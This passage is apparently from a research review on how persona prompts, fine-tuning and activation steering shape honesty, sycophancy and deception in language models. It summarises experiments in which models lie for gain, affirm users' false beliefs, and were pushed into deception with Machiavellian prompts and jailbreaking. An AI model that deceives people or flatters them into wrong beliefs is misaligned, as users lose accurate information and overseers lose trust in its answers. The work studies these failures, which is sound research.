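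High agreeableness increased cooperation in all three models, while the other traits had little effect. It also made the older models easier to exploit. Later models cooperated more selectively, becoming cautious with partners who didn't reciprocate, so an agreeable persona may be harder to exploit on a newer model. *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025), which used activation steering instead of prompts, also found that agreeableness increased exploitability more than any other Big Five trait did.

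These results resemble some human findings. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) cites a 2014 study by Kagel and McGee in which agreeableness strongly predicted cooperation in a repeated version of the game. It also cites a 2011 study by Lönnqvist and others in which low neuroticism and high openness predicted people's choices, but only when they played for real money. Models in these experiments have nothing like real money at stake, so it isn't obvious which human result they should match.

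A player who defects without having promised to cooperate hasn't lied. Researchers could turn the game into a test of honesty by letting the players exchange messages before each round and asking the model privately what it plans to do. A model that privately plans to defect and then promises to cooperate has lied. A broken promise alone wouldn't show that the model lied, because it might have changed its mind.

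### Conscientiousness and truthfulness tests

In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) tested how prompts for each Big Five trait affect truthfulness and sycophancy in GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and three Llama models. Each prompt lists adjectives for one trait at one level. For low conscientiousness, the prompt describes the model as "extremely irresponsible, extremely lazy" and so on.

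They measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions. In the sycophancy test, the model answered a factual question and the user then rejected its answer. The table compares high and low conscientiousness, with results averaged over prompt styles, prompt wordings and sampled answers. The paper labels the last measure "admits mistakes", which apparently means how often the model backed down.

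| Measure | High conscientiousness | Low conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, correct | 79.9% | 66.5% |
| General knowledge (MMLU), correct | 86.2% | 82.2% |
| Sycophancy test, first answer correct | 82.9% | 75.6% |
| Sycophancy test, "admits mistakes" | 29.3% | 76.1% |

This differs from the human evidence, where conscientiousness adds almost nothing to the prediction of cheating once honesty-humility is known, but the tests measure different things. Reporting a coin toss takes no knowledge or effort, so a careless person can do it as accurately as a careful one. A model that plays a negligent, lazy character will get more factual questions wrong, and the low-conscientiousness personas also did worse on general knowledge.

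Scores fell by 13.4 points on TruthfulQA and 4.0 points on general knowledge. The larger fall on TruthfulQA could reflect dishonesty or carelessness, because its wrong answers are popular misconceptions that a careless person would repeat. To tell which, researchers would have to ask the model what it believes when it isn't playing the role, as in the MASK benchmark. Even if the model then gave the right answer, a wrong answer from a character who is supposed to be ignorant seems more like acting than lying.

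The result for backing down has an even simpler explanation, which is that the first adjective in the low-conscientiousness prompt is "unsure". A model told that it is extremely unsure is following the prompt when it drops its answer after a user objects. The high-conscientiousness prompt includes "self-efficacious", which means confident in one's own abilities. Fitz and colleagues could check this explanation by removing those two words and rerunning the test. Their robustness checks don't address the problem because they varied the tone and order of the prompt but kept both words.

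High extraversion also lowered truthfulness, by 4.6 percentage points in GPT-4.1, 6.8 in Llama 4 and 9.4 in Llama 3, with little effect on general knowledge. Fitz and colleagues suggest that extraverts are more willing to deceive for social gain. That explanation seems doubtful because a multiple-choice test offers no social gain, and in people extraversion has at most a slight link with cheating. The model may instead be portraying a talkative, daring character as someone who believes popular misconceptions.

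The effect they discuss for neuroticism is on moral judgement. High neuroticism lowered Llama 3 70B's accuracy on everyday moral questions by 10.5 points. They list high openness among the settings that improve or preserve safety.

Agreeableness is the most relevant trait here, but its effects are almost impossible to interpret because each prompt sets both agreeableness and honesty-humility, in HEXACO terms. The high version includes "honest" and "humble", while the low version includes "dishonest" and "self-important". The truthfulness result that Fitz and colleagues highlight comes from a medium prompt, which tells the model to be neither high nor low. It raised Llama 4's score by 9.2 points compared with a neutral system prompt. A prompt that sets every trait to medium raised GPT-4.1's score by 3.9 points. That prompt describes the model as average in everything, including honesty, so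 some of the effects in these experiments may come from having a personality prompt at all.

Conscientiousness still matters to the tutoring company, even if it has nothing to do with lying, because a careless tutor misinforms its students and an unsure one abandons correct answers. Laziness also gives a tutor a motive for one kind of lie, which is claiming to have checked citations when it hasn't. A test of that lie might show an effect of conscientiousness that a coin-toss test wouldn't, but TruthfulQA can't show that effect.

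### Prompts for Machiavellianism

An early experiment, reported in *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2023), measured deception more directly. In one version, a house has a cheap object in one room and a very expensive object in another. Someone asks the model which room holds the expensive object, and the model chooses which room to point out. A second version used labels on boxes. The neutral tasks gave the model no reason to mislead anyone.

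To try to induce Machiavellianism, Hagendorff then told the model that its wealth was at stake and other people were its rivals, and asked it to describe how it might get what it wanted, even by unethical means. The model wrote about 100 words on this before doing the task. The table gives the share of deceptive choices.

| Model and task | Neutral | With the Machiavellian passage |
|---|---|---|
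| ChatGPT, rooms | 9.2% | 53.3% |
| ChatGPT, labels | 35.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4, rooms | 0.4% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4, labels | 22.9% | 90.8% |

Each task had only two options, so a model that chose at random would look deceptive half of the time. ChatGPT's results with the passage are close to that rate, so the long, partly encoded prompt may have confused it rather than made it manipulative. Random choice can't explain GPT-4's rate of 90.8%.

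The passage never mentions lying, but besides setting a trait, it gives the model a motive and rivals and encourages unethical strategies. Hagendorff also used jailbreaking techniques, which get around a model's safety training, because the models tended to refuse. The result is historically important because it showed that a prompt could raise deception sharply, but it provides little evidence about whether a Machiavellian character would lie without such encouragement.

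Later work with dark prompts has mostly measured things other than dishonest behavior. Popa and colleagues, for example, looked at questionnaire answers. Fitz and colleagues combined low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism into a profile meant to resemble the Dark Triad. It reduced accuracy on everyday moral questions by 26.4 points in GPT-4.1 and 22.0 in Llama 3 70B, while general knowledge fell by less than 3 points. The profile includes the same adjectives for carelessness as before, but the small drop in general knowledge means carelessness can't explain most of the drop in moral accuracy. However, the study tested whether the models judged actions correctly, and a model that judges a lie acceptable won't necessarily tell one.

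### Setting the two traits separately

A prompt that describes only one trait can change others too. In Fitz and colleagues' questionnaire checks, prompting GPT-4.1 for low conscientiousness lowered its conscientiousness score by 2.9 points on a five-point scale and its agreeableness score by 1.3. Prompting it for low agreeableness lowered its agreeableness score by 3.1 points and its conscientiousness score by 1.4. An experimenter who lowers agreeableness may also lower honesty-humility, and would then attribute any change in lying to agreeableness alone.

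A better experiment would combine the two traits in four personas: sincere and patient, sincere and irritable, insincere and patient, and insincere and irritable. Wang and colleagues' descriptions would be a good starting point, with the phrases about flattery, manipulation and breaking rules removed. Researchers would then check that each prompt had changed the intended trait and left the other roughly the same, using a questionnaire and preferably also ratings from people who read the personas' ordinary conversations.

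The task could be the one the tutoring company worries about. Each persona would get an essay with ten citations and a tool for looking them up, and would be told to check them all and report back. If the tool is slow and some of the links are broken, the persona has a reason to skip some checks and claim it did them. The tool's log would show which citations the persona had opened, so researchers could identify individual false claims, which they can't do in a coin-toss task. They could then ask in neutral terms what the model believed it had checked.

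## Fine-tuning experiments on warmth and dark traits

Researchers have used fine-tuning to make some models kinder and others more callous. Models trained to sound warm made more factual errors and agreed more often with users' false beliefs, although a later replication suggests that fine-tuning in any tone has some of this effect. Models trained on answers to Dark Triad questionnaires told more self-serving lies. Neither kind of training changed honesty-humility on its own.

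### Making a model warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 of ChatGPT's replies in a warmer style while keeping the facts the same. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations. The study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, reported nearly the same results.

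To check that the training worked, they scored each model's replies with GPT-2, a small and old language model. The score compares how probable a reply is after a friendly introduction and after an unfriendly one:

$$W(x) = \log P(x \mid \text{“My friend said”}) - \log P(x \mid \text{“The stranger said”})$$

where $x$ is the reply. The real score uses several introductions of each kind, including "mentor" and "enemy". Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested the models at that point. People also rated the trained models' replies as warmer.

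That second check matters because Shi and colleagues later tested the GPT-2 score on pairs of replies to the same question. It picked the reply people found more empathetic only 31% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-4o. The score probably reflects closeness and informality more than sympathy.

The full rewriting instructions in the preprint describe warm replies as sounding "as if spoken by someone's closest and most supportive friend", with empathy, reassurance, validation of feelings, informal language and the word "we". In Big Five terms, this is mostly the warmth facet of extraversion, plus altruism and tender-mindedness from agreeableness. The instructions don't cover the patience, forgiveness or flexibility of HEXACO agreeableness, or modesty or greed.

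### More errors, especially with sad users

Ibrahim and colleagues tested the models on general knowledge (TriviaQA), popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medical questions (MedQA) and conspiracy theories (from the MASK benchmark). The models answered in free text, and GPT-4o graded the answers. Before warmth training, error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The training raised them by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase was 7.4 points after adjusting for differences between models and tasks.

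They also added a sentence of personal context to each question, such as one in which the user feels discouraged, and in some cases a wrong answer that the user believed. The table shows how many percentage points warmth training added to each model's error rate, averaged over the four tests. The figures come from the preprint.

| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
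|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

Warm models had error rates 10 to 30 points higher than the originals in the worst combinations of model and situation, which is the range the abstract reports. On plain questions, only Mistral Small's error rate rose by at least 10 points.

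Sadness increased the average gap between warm and original models from 7.4 to 11.9 points, more than any other context. The gap grew a lot in both Llama models and Qwen2.5, but shrank in Mistral Small and GPT-4o. The tutoring company would have more reason to worry about discouraged students if it fine-tuned a Llama model or Qwen2.5 than if it fine-tuned GPT-4o. Anger, happiness and expressions of closeness made no significant difference, and the gap narrowed to 5.2 points when users expressed admiration for the model.

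Ibrahim and colleagues define sycophancy narrowly, as affirming what the user believes whether or not it is correct. With a false belief in the question, warm models made 11.0 points more errors than the originals. But they already made 7.6 points more errors without one, averaged over all the contexts. To find the part that is due to the user's belief, one has to subtract:

$$\Delta_{\text{syc}} = (E^{\text{warm}}_{\text{belief}} - E^{\text{orig}}_{\text{belief}}) - (E^{\text{warm}}_{\text{none}} - E^{\text{orig}}_{\text{none}}) = 11.0 - 7.6 = 3.4$$

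Here $E$ is the error rate, with or without a false belief. About two thirds of the warm models' extra errors would have happened without a false belief. The abstract of the preprint and the introduction of the *Nature* paper both emphasize beliefs, and the introduction says that warm models are about 40% more likely to affirm incorrect beliefs. This figure seems to come from the ratio of the two error rates when a false belief is present, so it includes errors that have nothing to do with the user.

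The subtraction also gives different results for different models. Adding a false belief to an otherwise plain question raised the error rate of the original GPT-4o by 2.4 points and that of the warm version by 5.1. The increase was also larger after warmth training in Llama 3.1 8B (4.0 before, 9.0 after) and Qwen2.5 (3.8 and 7.3). It was about the same in Llama 3.1 70B (6.7 and 6.4) and slightly smaller in Mistral Small (7.4 and 5.6). Warmth training made three of the five models more sycophantic in the strict sense, by about 3 to 5 points.

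### Whether warmth or fine-tuning did the damage

Fine-tuning can make a model worse for reasons unrelated to the persona, and Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several of them. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama 3.1 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models' answers were shorter, which left less room to mention the right answer, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

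Refusals may explain a little more. The analysis leaves out questions that a model declined to answer, except those about conspiracy theories. According to the preprint, the two original Llama models declined about 5% of the medical questions, and their warm versions declined 0.4%. If both versions would get the extra questions wrong, the warm versions' medical error rates would rise by up to 5 percentage points just because they attempted more. The other three models' refusal rates hardly changed, so refusals can't explain the overall result.

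For the most important control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained "cold" versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, but with concise, emotionally neutral replies. Across situations, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. Training was unstable for GPT-4o, so they had to use a lower learning rate for its cold version than for its warm one, which makes that comparison less even than the others.

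Shi and colleagues argue that a neutral control is needed as well as a cold one. They rebuilt the dataset from the same source at about ten times the size, with 15,870 conversations, and used it to train three 8-billion-parameter models: Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1. They trained one copy of each model on the original replies, with the tone unchanged, and another on warm rewrites.

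They then made a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, including mathematics problems, medical questions and requests for emotional support. One version had warm replies throughout. In the other, which they call adaptive, the tone depended on the subject. The table shows the average change across the three models, in percentage points. They measured honesty with the same MASK score as in their prompting experiments.

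| Test | Chat data, neutral | Chat data, warm | Test-like data, warm | Test-like data, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | −7.0 | −6.7 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA | −7.0 | −5.7 | −0.7 | −2.3 |
| MedQA | −5.0 | −5.3 | 0.0 | −3.3 |
| Honesty (MASK) | −3.3 | +5.0 | −15.0 | +2.0 |

Training on the original replies reduced accuracy by about as much as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the loss came from the mismatch between chat data and factual tests, and that seems right for these models.

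It is harder to explain why Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models didn't get worse too. The instruction to be direct may improve accuracy and hide the damage from fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 70B got 7.1 points better on plain questions after cold training, which suggests something like this. Another possibility is that the chat replies came from an early version of ChatGPT, and that training a small model on ten times as many of them teaches it to imitate weaker answers. The tests also differed, since Shi and colleagues used multiple choice for TruthfulQA and MedQA.

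Neither study rules out the other's explanation. Ibrahim and colleagues had no neutral control, and Shi and colleagues tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters. The only model in both studies, Llama 3.1 8B, has no cold version. Warmth training probably does reduce accuracy in some larger models, because the accuracy gap between their warm and cold versions was large and both versions were trained on the same conversations. But the cold replies were also supposed to be direct, so the versions differ partly in frankness. To separate the effects of warmth and frankness, someone would have to train the larger models on the unchanged replies.

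### Lies or lost accuracy

Ibrahim and colleagues didn't ask the warm models what they believed, so their results can't show whether a wrong answer was a lie. Many of the errors don't look like kind lies, because the questions had no bearing on anyone's feelings. When asked who led the Scottish National Party in 2000, the warm version of Mistral Small apologised for an earlier mix-up that had never happened, told the user they were right, and then gave the wrong name. When asked for the deadliest war that the United States stayed out of, the warm GPT-4o named the Second World War and added that the United States had played a significant role in it.

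These examples suggest a cruder mechanism than a wish to spare someone's feelings. A language model writes one word at a time, and each word has to fit what came before. If a model has learned to open with "You're absolutely right", the rest of its reply has to agree, even if it would have said something else had it started with the answer. This is speculative, but one could test it by having the warm models answer first and add the kind words afterwards.

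However, the warm models' results on standard knowledge tests show that they kept most of their knowledge. Those tests require a letter or a number, which leaves little room for warmth. If a model answers a question correctly on such a test but gives a sad user the wrong answer, its statement differs from its belief, at least as Ren and colleagues measure belief in the MASK benchmark. Ibrahim and colleagues used different questions for the two kinds of test, so their results don't show how often this happened.

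The test-like data in the replication provide more direct evidence. After warm training on these data, accuracy hardly changed in the three models, but honesty fell by 23 points in Llama 3.1, 9 in Qwen3 and 13 in DeepSeek-R1. This is what one would expect if warmth made models less honest without making them less knowledgeable. It is also in some tension with Shi and colleagues' title, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat*.

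But there are good reasons not to rely too much on this result. The honesty test is short, so the drop in Qwen3 could be chance. The test-like data had no neutral version, which is the control that Shi and colleagues say earlier work lacked. Any fine-tuning also changes the honesty score a lot. Neutral training on the chat data changed it by −16, +32 and −26 points in the three models.

The test also includes requests for disinformation, such as a persuasive article arguing that the moon landing was a hoax. Warm training could lower the score just by making models more willing to write what users ask for, and that willingness would be closer to HEXACO flexibility than to insincerity.

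Shi and colleagues also added emotional sentences to the questions, expressing sadness, anger, happiness or desperation. Honesty rose in all six versions of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 they tested, and by 9 points in each of the warm versions. Accuracy on TriviaQA and MedQA fell by between 1 and 5 points in the warm versions. So an emotional user doesn't generally make a warm model more willing to write disinformation. The harm that Ibrahim and colleagues found with sad users seems specific to factual questions, where the model has to choose between comforting the user and correcting them, or at least do both in one reply.

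### Keeping the warmth

In the adaptive data, replies were direct for mathematics and logic, firm when correcting a user, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support. The adaptive models were more honest than the fully warm versions, by 15 points in Llama 3.1, 29 in Qwen3 and 7 in DeepSeek-R1. They were also a little less warm. Across the three models and six measures of empathy, the fully warm version scored higher than both the adaptive version and the original in 17 of 18 comparisons.

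This approach makes sense for a tutor, which could be warm with a discouraged student and firm about a wrong date. But Shi and colleagues assigned each tone to a whole source dataset, so the models rarely had to learn how to answer a message that calls for both. A student who writes "I feel so stupid, but it was 1831, wasn't it?" needs comfort and a correction in the same reply.

Rewarding empathy directly doesn't solve the problem. Shi and colleagues trained another model, Qwen2.5 7B, with reinforcement learning, using a judge model to score each reply mainly on how well it understood and addressed the user's feelings. Empathy on counselling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, while honesty and accuracy on TriviaQA each fell by about 6 points. This was a single run, and the fall in honesty is small enough to be due to chance. Still, a reward for empathy doesn't penalize a model for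 becoming less accurate.

*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) tries to keep the warmth while separating it from compliance with unsafe requests. A model's internal directions for warmth and compliance may overlap, in which case pushing the model towards one also pushes it towards the other. The two directions became less aligned after fine-tuning in all four models tested, but this happened under both training conditions, so the low-agreeableness persona can't fully explain the change. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports a similar overlap between warmth and sycophancy.

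Newer models still have trouble with this balance, even without fine-tuning. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in longer conversations. With an ordinary prompt, they were often sycophantic but rarely cold. A prompt to prioritise accuracy made all eight less sycophantic, but seven of them then failed more often to validate users when they deserved it. Counting only sycophantic replies would not reveal this side effect, which still appeared in two of the four models given a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth.

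### Training on Dark Triad answers

Lulla and colleagues studied dishonesty by making models callous rather than warm. They fine-tuned seven base models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, on answers to standard questionnaires for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. For each model, they trained one version on each trait, one on all three together, and four "light" versions on the opposite answers.

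They measured the result with the Short Dark Triad, a different questionnaire in which respondents rate nine statements for each trait from 1 to 5. None of its statements appeared in the training data. They also gave the models some of the tasks that 318 people had completed in the first part of the study, including a sender–receiver task.

In a sender–receiver task, one player (the sender) knows how much each of two options pays, and the other (the receiver) chooses between them without knowing. Suppose option A pays the sender $5 and the receiver $15, while option B pays the sender $15 and the receiver $5. The sender tells the receiver which option is better for the receiver. If the sender recommends B, the message is false, and if the receiver follows it, the sender gets $10 more and the receiver $10 less than under A.

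In this task the researcher can see exactly who lied, which isn't possible with a coin toss. The task is also closer to the tutoring company's problem, because a victim relies on what the sender says.

Each participant and model had six turns. In three, a lie would benefit the sender and harm the receiver. In the other three, which Lulla and colleagues call prosocial honesty, telling the truth would help the receiver and harm the sender little or not at all. The table lists the models' results, starting with the average Short Dark Triad scores.

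| Version | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy | Self-serving lies | Prosocial honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 | 34% | 80% |
| Machiavellian | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.86 | 48% | 74% |
| Narcissistic | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.36 | 54% | 60% |
| Psychopathic | 3.96 | 3.44 | 3.58 | 51% | 67% |
| All three traits | 3.99 | 3.76 | 3.57 | 48% | 77% |

Every dark version told more self-serving lies than the original models. The change in prosocial honesty was weaker. A model's version explained 32% of the variation in self-serving lies but only 5% in prosocial honesty (both figures include the light versions).

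Part of this increase may be damage from fine-tuning. Each turn has two options, so a model that chose at random would lie half the time and tell the helpful truth half the time. The narcissistic and psychopathic versions are close to those rates. Lulla and colleagues acknowledge that the trained models follow instructions less well than the originals because they overfitted to the short answers in the training data.

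Random answers can't explain all of the results. In moral dilemmas where a harmful act would do more good than harm, the original models endorsed the act 50% of the time and the dark versions about 70%. The light versions also moved in the opposite direction on the Short Dark Triad, to an average of 1.89. The models clearly learned something about character from the training, but it is uncertain how much of the extra lying came from what they learned. A version trained on answers about harmless preferences, such as tea or coffee, would show how much damage this kind of training does by itself.

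### Whether the models mirror people

Lulla and colleagues say that the trained models "closely mirrored human antisocial profiles". Their main evidence on lying is that narcissism was the trait most strongly linked to self-serving lies in people, and that the narcissistic versions of the models told the most of these lies.

The human half of this comparison is weak. Lulla and colleagues used a kind of regression that drops predictors with little to contribute, and predicted each trait from people's behaviour in the tasks, their empathy scores, and their age and gender. They measured how well this worked on people the regression had not seen:

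$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

where $y_i$ is a person's trait score, $\hat y_i$ the predicted score and $\bar y$ the average. Perfect predictions give 1, and predicting the average for everyone gives about 0. For narcissism, $R^2$ was −0.09, so one would have done better to ignore all the tasks and guess the average. An individual link can still be real when the regression as a whole is useless, but the coefficient for self-serving lies was small (0.09, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.15).

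The regressions for Machiavellianism and psychopathy explained more of the variance, with an $R^2$ of 0.26 and 0.54 respectively, but self-serving lies were dropped as a predictor from both. Among the 277 people with complete data, knowing how often someone lied for money did not improve the prediction of how Machiavellian they were. In the language models, Machiavellian training raised lying from 34% to 48%.

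The evidence from the models is not much stronger. Each version took the test 35 times (five times on each of seven base models), with three chances per test to tell a self-serving lie, for a total of 105 choices. The difference between 54% for the narcissistic versions and 48% for the Machiavellian ones is well within what chance would produce, even if all the choices were independent. Repeated answers from one model are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. The ranking of the three traits could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

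The training also didn't produce three distinct personalities. All four dark versions scored highest on Machiavellianism, whichever trait they were trained on. Compared with the original models, all four changed most on psychopathy, and the Machiavellian version ended up scoring higher on psychopathy than the psychopathic one. The three traits overlap in people as well, so some of this overlap is human-like. But training on the narcissism questionnaire raised psychopathy more than narcissism, so it didn't give the model a narcissist's profile.

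The models matched people on some of the finer patterns but not others. Narcissistic people in the study reported understanding other people's emotions well, and so did the narcissistic versions of the models (4.16, compared with 3.62 for the original models). Taking pleasure in other people's suffering was most closely linked to psychopathy in people, but it increased most in the Machiavellian versions of the models.

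The models' results were closer to those of the larger study by Hilbig and colleagues than to those of Lulla and colleagues' own participants. In the larger study, the dark traits predicted cheating mostly through what they have in common. All four dark versions of the model lied at similar rates, which is equally consistent with the character account and the single-dimension account.

### What the training data already contained

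Lulla and colleagues point out that the training data included no instructions to deceive anyone, but it did include opinions about deceiving people. By a rough count, a third of the 36 statements for Machiavellianism concern lying, cheating, flattery or hiding one's motives. One of them, for example, is that honesty is always the best policy. A model that learns to reject that statement and then lies in a game has generalised, but not very far. The same objection applies to the fairness items in studies of people.

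Narcissism is a better test because most of its 40 statements are about enjoying attention, wanting to lead or being special, and only a couple are about manipulating others. The narcissistic versions still lied at least as much as the rest. In HEXACO terms, this training mainly lowered modesty, and in people, low modesty predicted cheating about as well as low fairness did. This may be the closest any fine-tuning experiment has come to the human result, but it's hard to be sure because training may have damaged the models.

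The models may also have been role-playing, since the training setup included an instruction that described the model as simulating personality profiles for psychological research. A model that lies because it is playing a narcissist in a study may be no less honest elsewhere. Testing the trained models without that instruction, on a task that doesn't resemble a psychology experiment, would help settle this.

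### Kindness and callousness compared

Training for warmth and training for dark traits appear to raise different kinds of dishonesty, but researchers haven't tested this directly. Ibrahim and colleagues measured whether warm models affirm false beliefs, but didn't give them a chance to lie for their own benefit. Lulla and colleagues measured self-serving lies, but didn't check whether their dark models flatter users or give in to them. Running both tests on both sets of models would take fairly little work.

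The warmth results count against the single-dimension account. If training only moved models along a line from bad to good, teaching them to be caring should have made them less sycophantic, but it made three of the five models more sycophantic. The character account fits these results better, because kind people tell white lies. But it doesn't explain why training a model to be kind would make it get wrong who led a political party, so part of the effect probably has nothing to do with character.

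Neither experiment isolates honesty-humility. Warmth training mostly changed other traits. Dark training lowered all four facets of honesty-humility at once, along with empathy, caution and respect for rules. For example, the psychopathy questionnaire also includes items on gambling, horror movies and fast driving. A model trained on those answers might lie because it is insincere, doesn't care about the receiver, or likes taking risks.

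A cleaner experiment would use the same method with narrower questionnaires. One copy of a model would learn from answers about modesty and greed, with every statement about lying or cheating removed. A second would learn from answers about patience and forgiveness, and a third from answers about food and weather. All three would then play the sender and also talk to a student who insists on the wrong date. If the human pattern holds, learning high rather than low answers should affect self-serving lies only in the first copy.

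If the tutoring company fine-tunes a warm tutor that makes more mistakes than the original model, it won't know whether the warmth caused the increase. It should also train a tutor on the same lessons in a neutral tone, and test both with students who are upset and mistaken.

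## Steering experiments on traits inside a model

Activation steering needs no persona prompt or further training, so it avoids some of the problems of prompting and fine-tuning. Researchers have steered models towards evil, sycophancy, gentleness and every facet of honesty-humility. Steering one trait often changes others, but few of these experiments tested for lying. In the main one that did, steering made a model more exploitative and callous but apparently no more deceptive, though this result is much weaker than it looks.

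### Persona vectors and sparse autoencoder features

A persona vector is a steering direction for one trait. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that Chen and others published in 2025. The researcher writes five pairs of opposed instructions, such as one to flatter the user and one to be candid, and 20 questions that give the trait a chance to appear. The model answers every question under every instruction, giving 200 replies. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations for the flattering and the candid replies at one layer.

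Moskvoretskii and colleagues also have another model score each reply for the trait and for coherence, and they discard replies that fail on either. They then steer with

$$h' = h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

where $h$ is the model's activations, $v$ the persona vector, $\lVert v\rVert$ its length, and $\mu$ the average length of the model's activations at that layer. This makes $c$ a fraction. If $c$ is 0.3, the push is 30% as long as a typical activation, whichever model it is.

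A steered model has no trait word in its prompt, but steering doesn't fully rule out the wording account, because the steering vector comes from replies to instructions that describe the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) defines "evil" partly as pursuing deceptive outcomes. If a model lies more when steered towards evil, that definition may be the reason.

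Sparse autoencoder features come from the opposite direction. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a very large set:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is how active the feature is, and $b$ is a constant. Training keeps almost every $f_i$ at zero. The autoencoders in *Your LLM, Your Style* have 131,072 features, of which only 64 are active at a time. Nobody chooses the features in advance, so a language model usually labels them after training, based on the text that activates each one. Researchers then steer by increasing the activity of the features they want.

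A persona vector starts from a trait, while a feature starts from the model's activations and may not match any trait a psychologist would recognise. Izawa and colleagues note that features can also change if researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random starting point.

Steering models towards extreme personas can also quickly make their replies incoherent, as Izawa and colleagues found. Even then, scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test changed by less than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination. A good score on such a test therefore doesn't prove that a steered model's false statement was a lie, because the model may have lost the ability to write a sensible answer.

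### Evil, sycophancy and hallucination

If models had a single dimension from good to bad, the vectors for bad traits should overlap, and pushing a model towards one bad trait should bring out the others. In both models that Izawa and colleagues studied closely, the same three attention heads (components that carry information from earlier words to later ones) contributed most to the vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, or making things up. But these heads seem to control style in general rather than badness, since they also contributed most to the vectors for being humorous, passionate and helpless.

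*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares the vectors for the same three traits with features similar to those of a sparse autoencoder. No single feature matched any of the vectors well. The best match had a cosine of 0.38, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The evil vector combined features for violence, manipulation and attempts to get around a model's safety training. The evil and hallucination vectors shared a feature for elaborate, dramatic prose, so they may overlap partly because villains and fabricated stories both tend to be written that way.

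Sycophancy seems less closely tied to evil and impoliteness than those two traits are to each other. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tracked four persona vectors through the initial training of OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model. The vectors for evil and impoliteness changed in parallel, while the one for sycophancy changed little. This resembles the prompting result in which disagreeable personas were abusive and insincere ones were charming.

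The sycophancy vector also covers only some kinds of sycophancy. Moskvoretskii and colleagues checked the replies used to build it for three behaviours: validating the user's emotions, avoiding direct criticism of a problematic view, and accepting a doubtful premise. Emotional validation was rare. Avoiding direct criticism became less common as OLMo-3's training went on, but not in a second model, Apertus. The researchers think their choice of questions partly explains which behaviours appeared. Because the vector probably has little to do with behaviour like comforting a discouraged student, steering with it wouldn't reveal much about lies told out of kindness.

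Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3 8B towards two traits at once, using all 171 pairs of 19 traits. Steering towards evil and sycophancy together weakened both, and each trait scored more than 20 points out of 100 lower than when the model was steered towards it alone. This fits poorly with the single-dimension account, but steering strongly towards two traits may just have damaged the text. The same thing happened with 40 of the pairs, and the vectors in those pairs were slightly more alike than in the pairs that combined well (an average cosine similarity of 0.24 against 0.13).

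Mahadik and Skapars (2026) provide some evidence on the other side in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*. They had two small Llama models play deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a whistleblower, as well as flatterers and critics. Directions from the combined roles helped classifiers detect both deception and sycophancy in new data. This suggests the two have something in common, although Mahadik and Skapars had themselves sorted the roles into harmful and harmless. They also didn't steer the models, and a direction that helps detect a behaviour may not cause it.

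### Steering honesty-humility and compliance

*Your LLM, Your Style* covers all four facets of honesty-humility and three kinds of compliance from a questionnaire about pressure: yielding to end an uncomfortable disagreement, obeying because someone expects it, and going along with people to be liked. For each trait, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 40 situations with two opposed responses and a reason for each. The researchers built one vector from the reasons and another from the responses. They tested seven open models on new situations with two options.

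Across these seven traits and 13 others, such as risk-taking and impulsivity, the models chose the riskier or less honest option 21% of the time without steering. Steering with the vectors from the reasons raised this rate to 83% in one direction and lowered it to 10% in the other. The researchers didn't test separately whether the steered models told lies.

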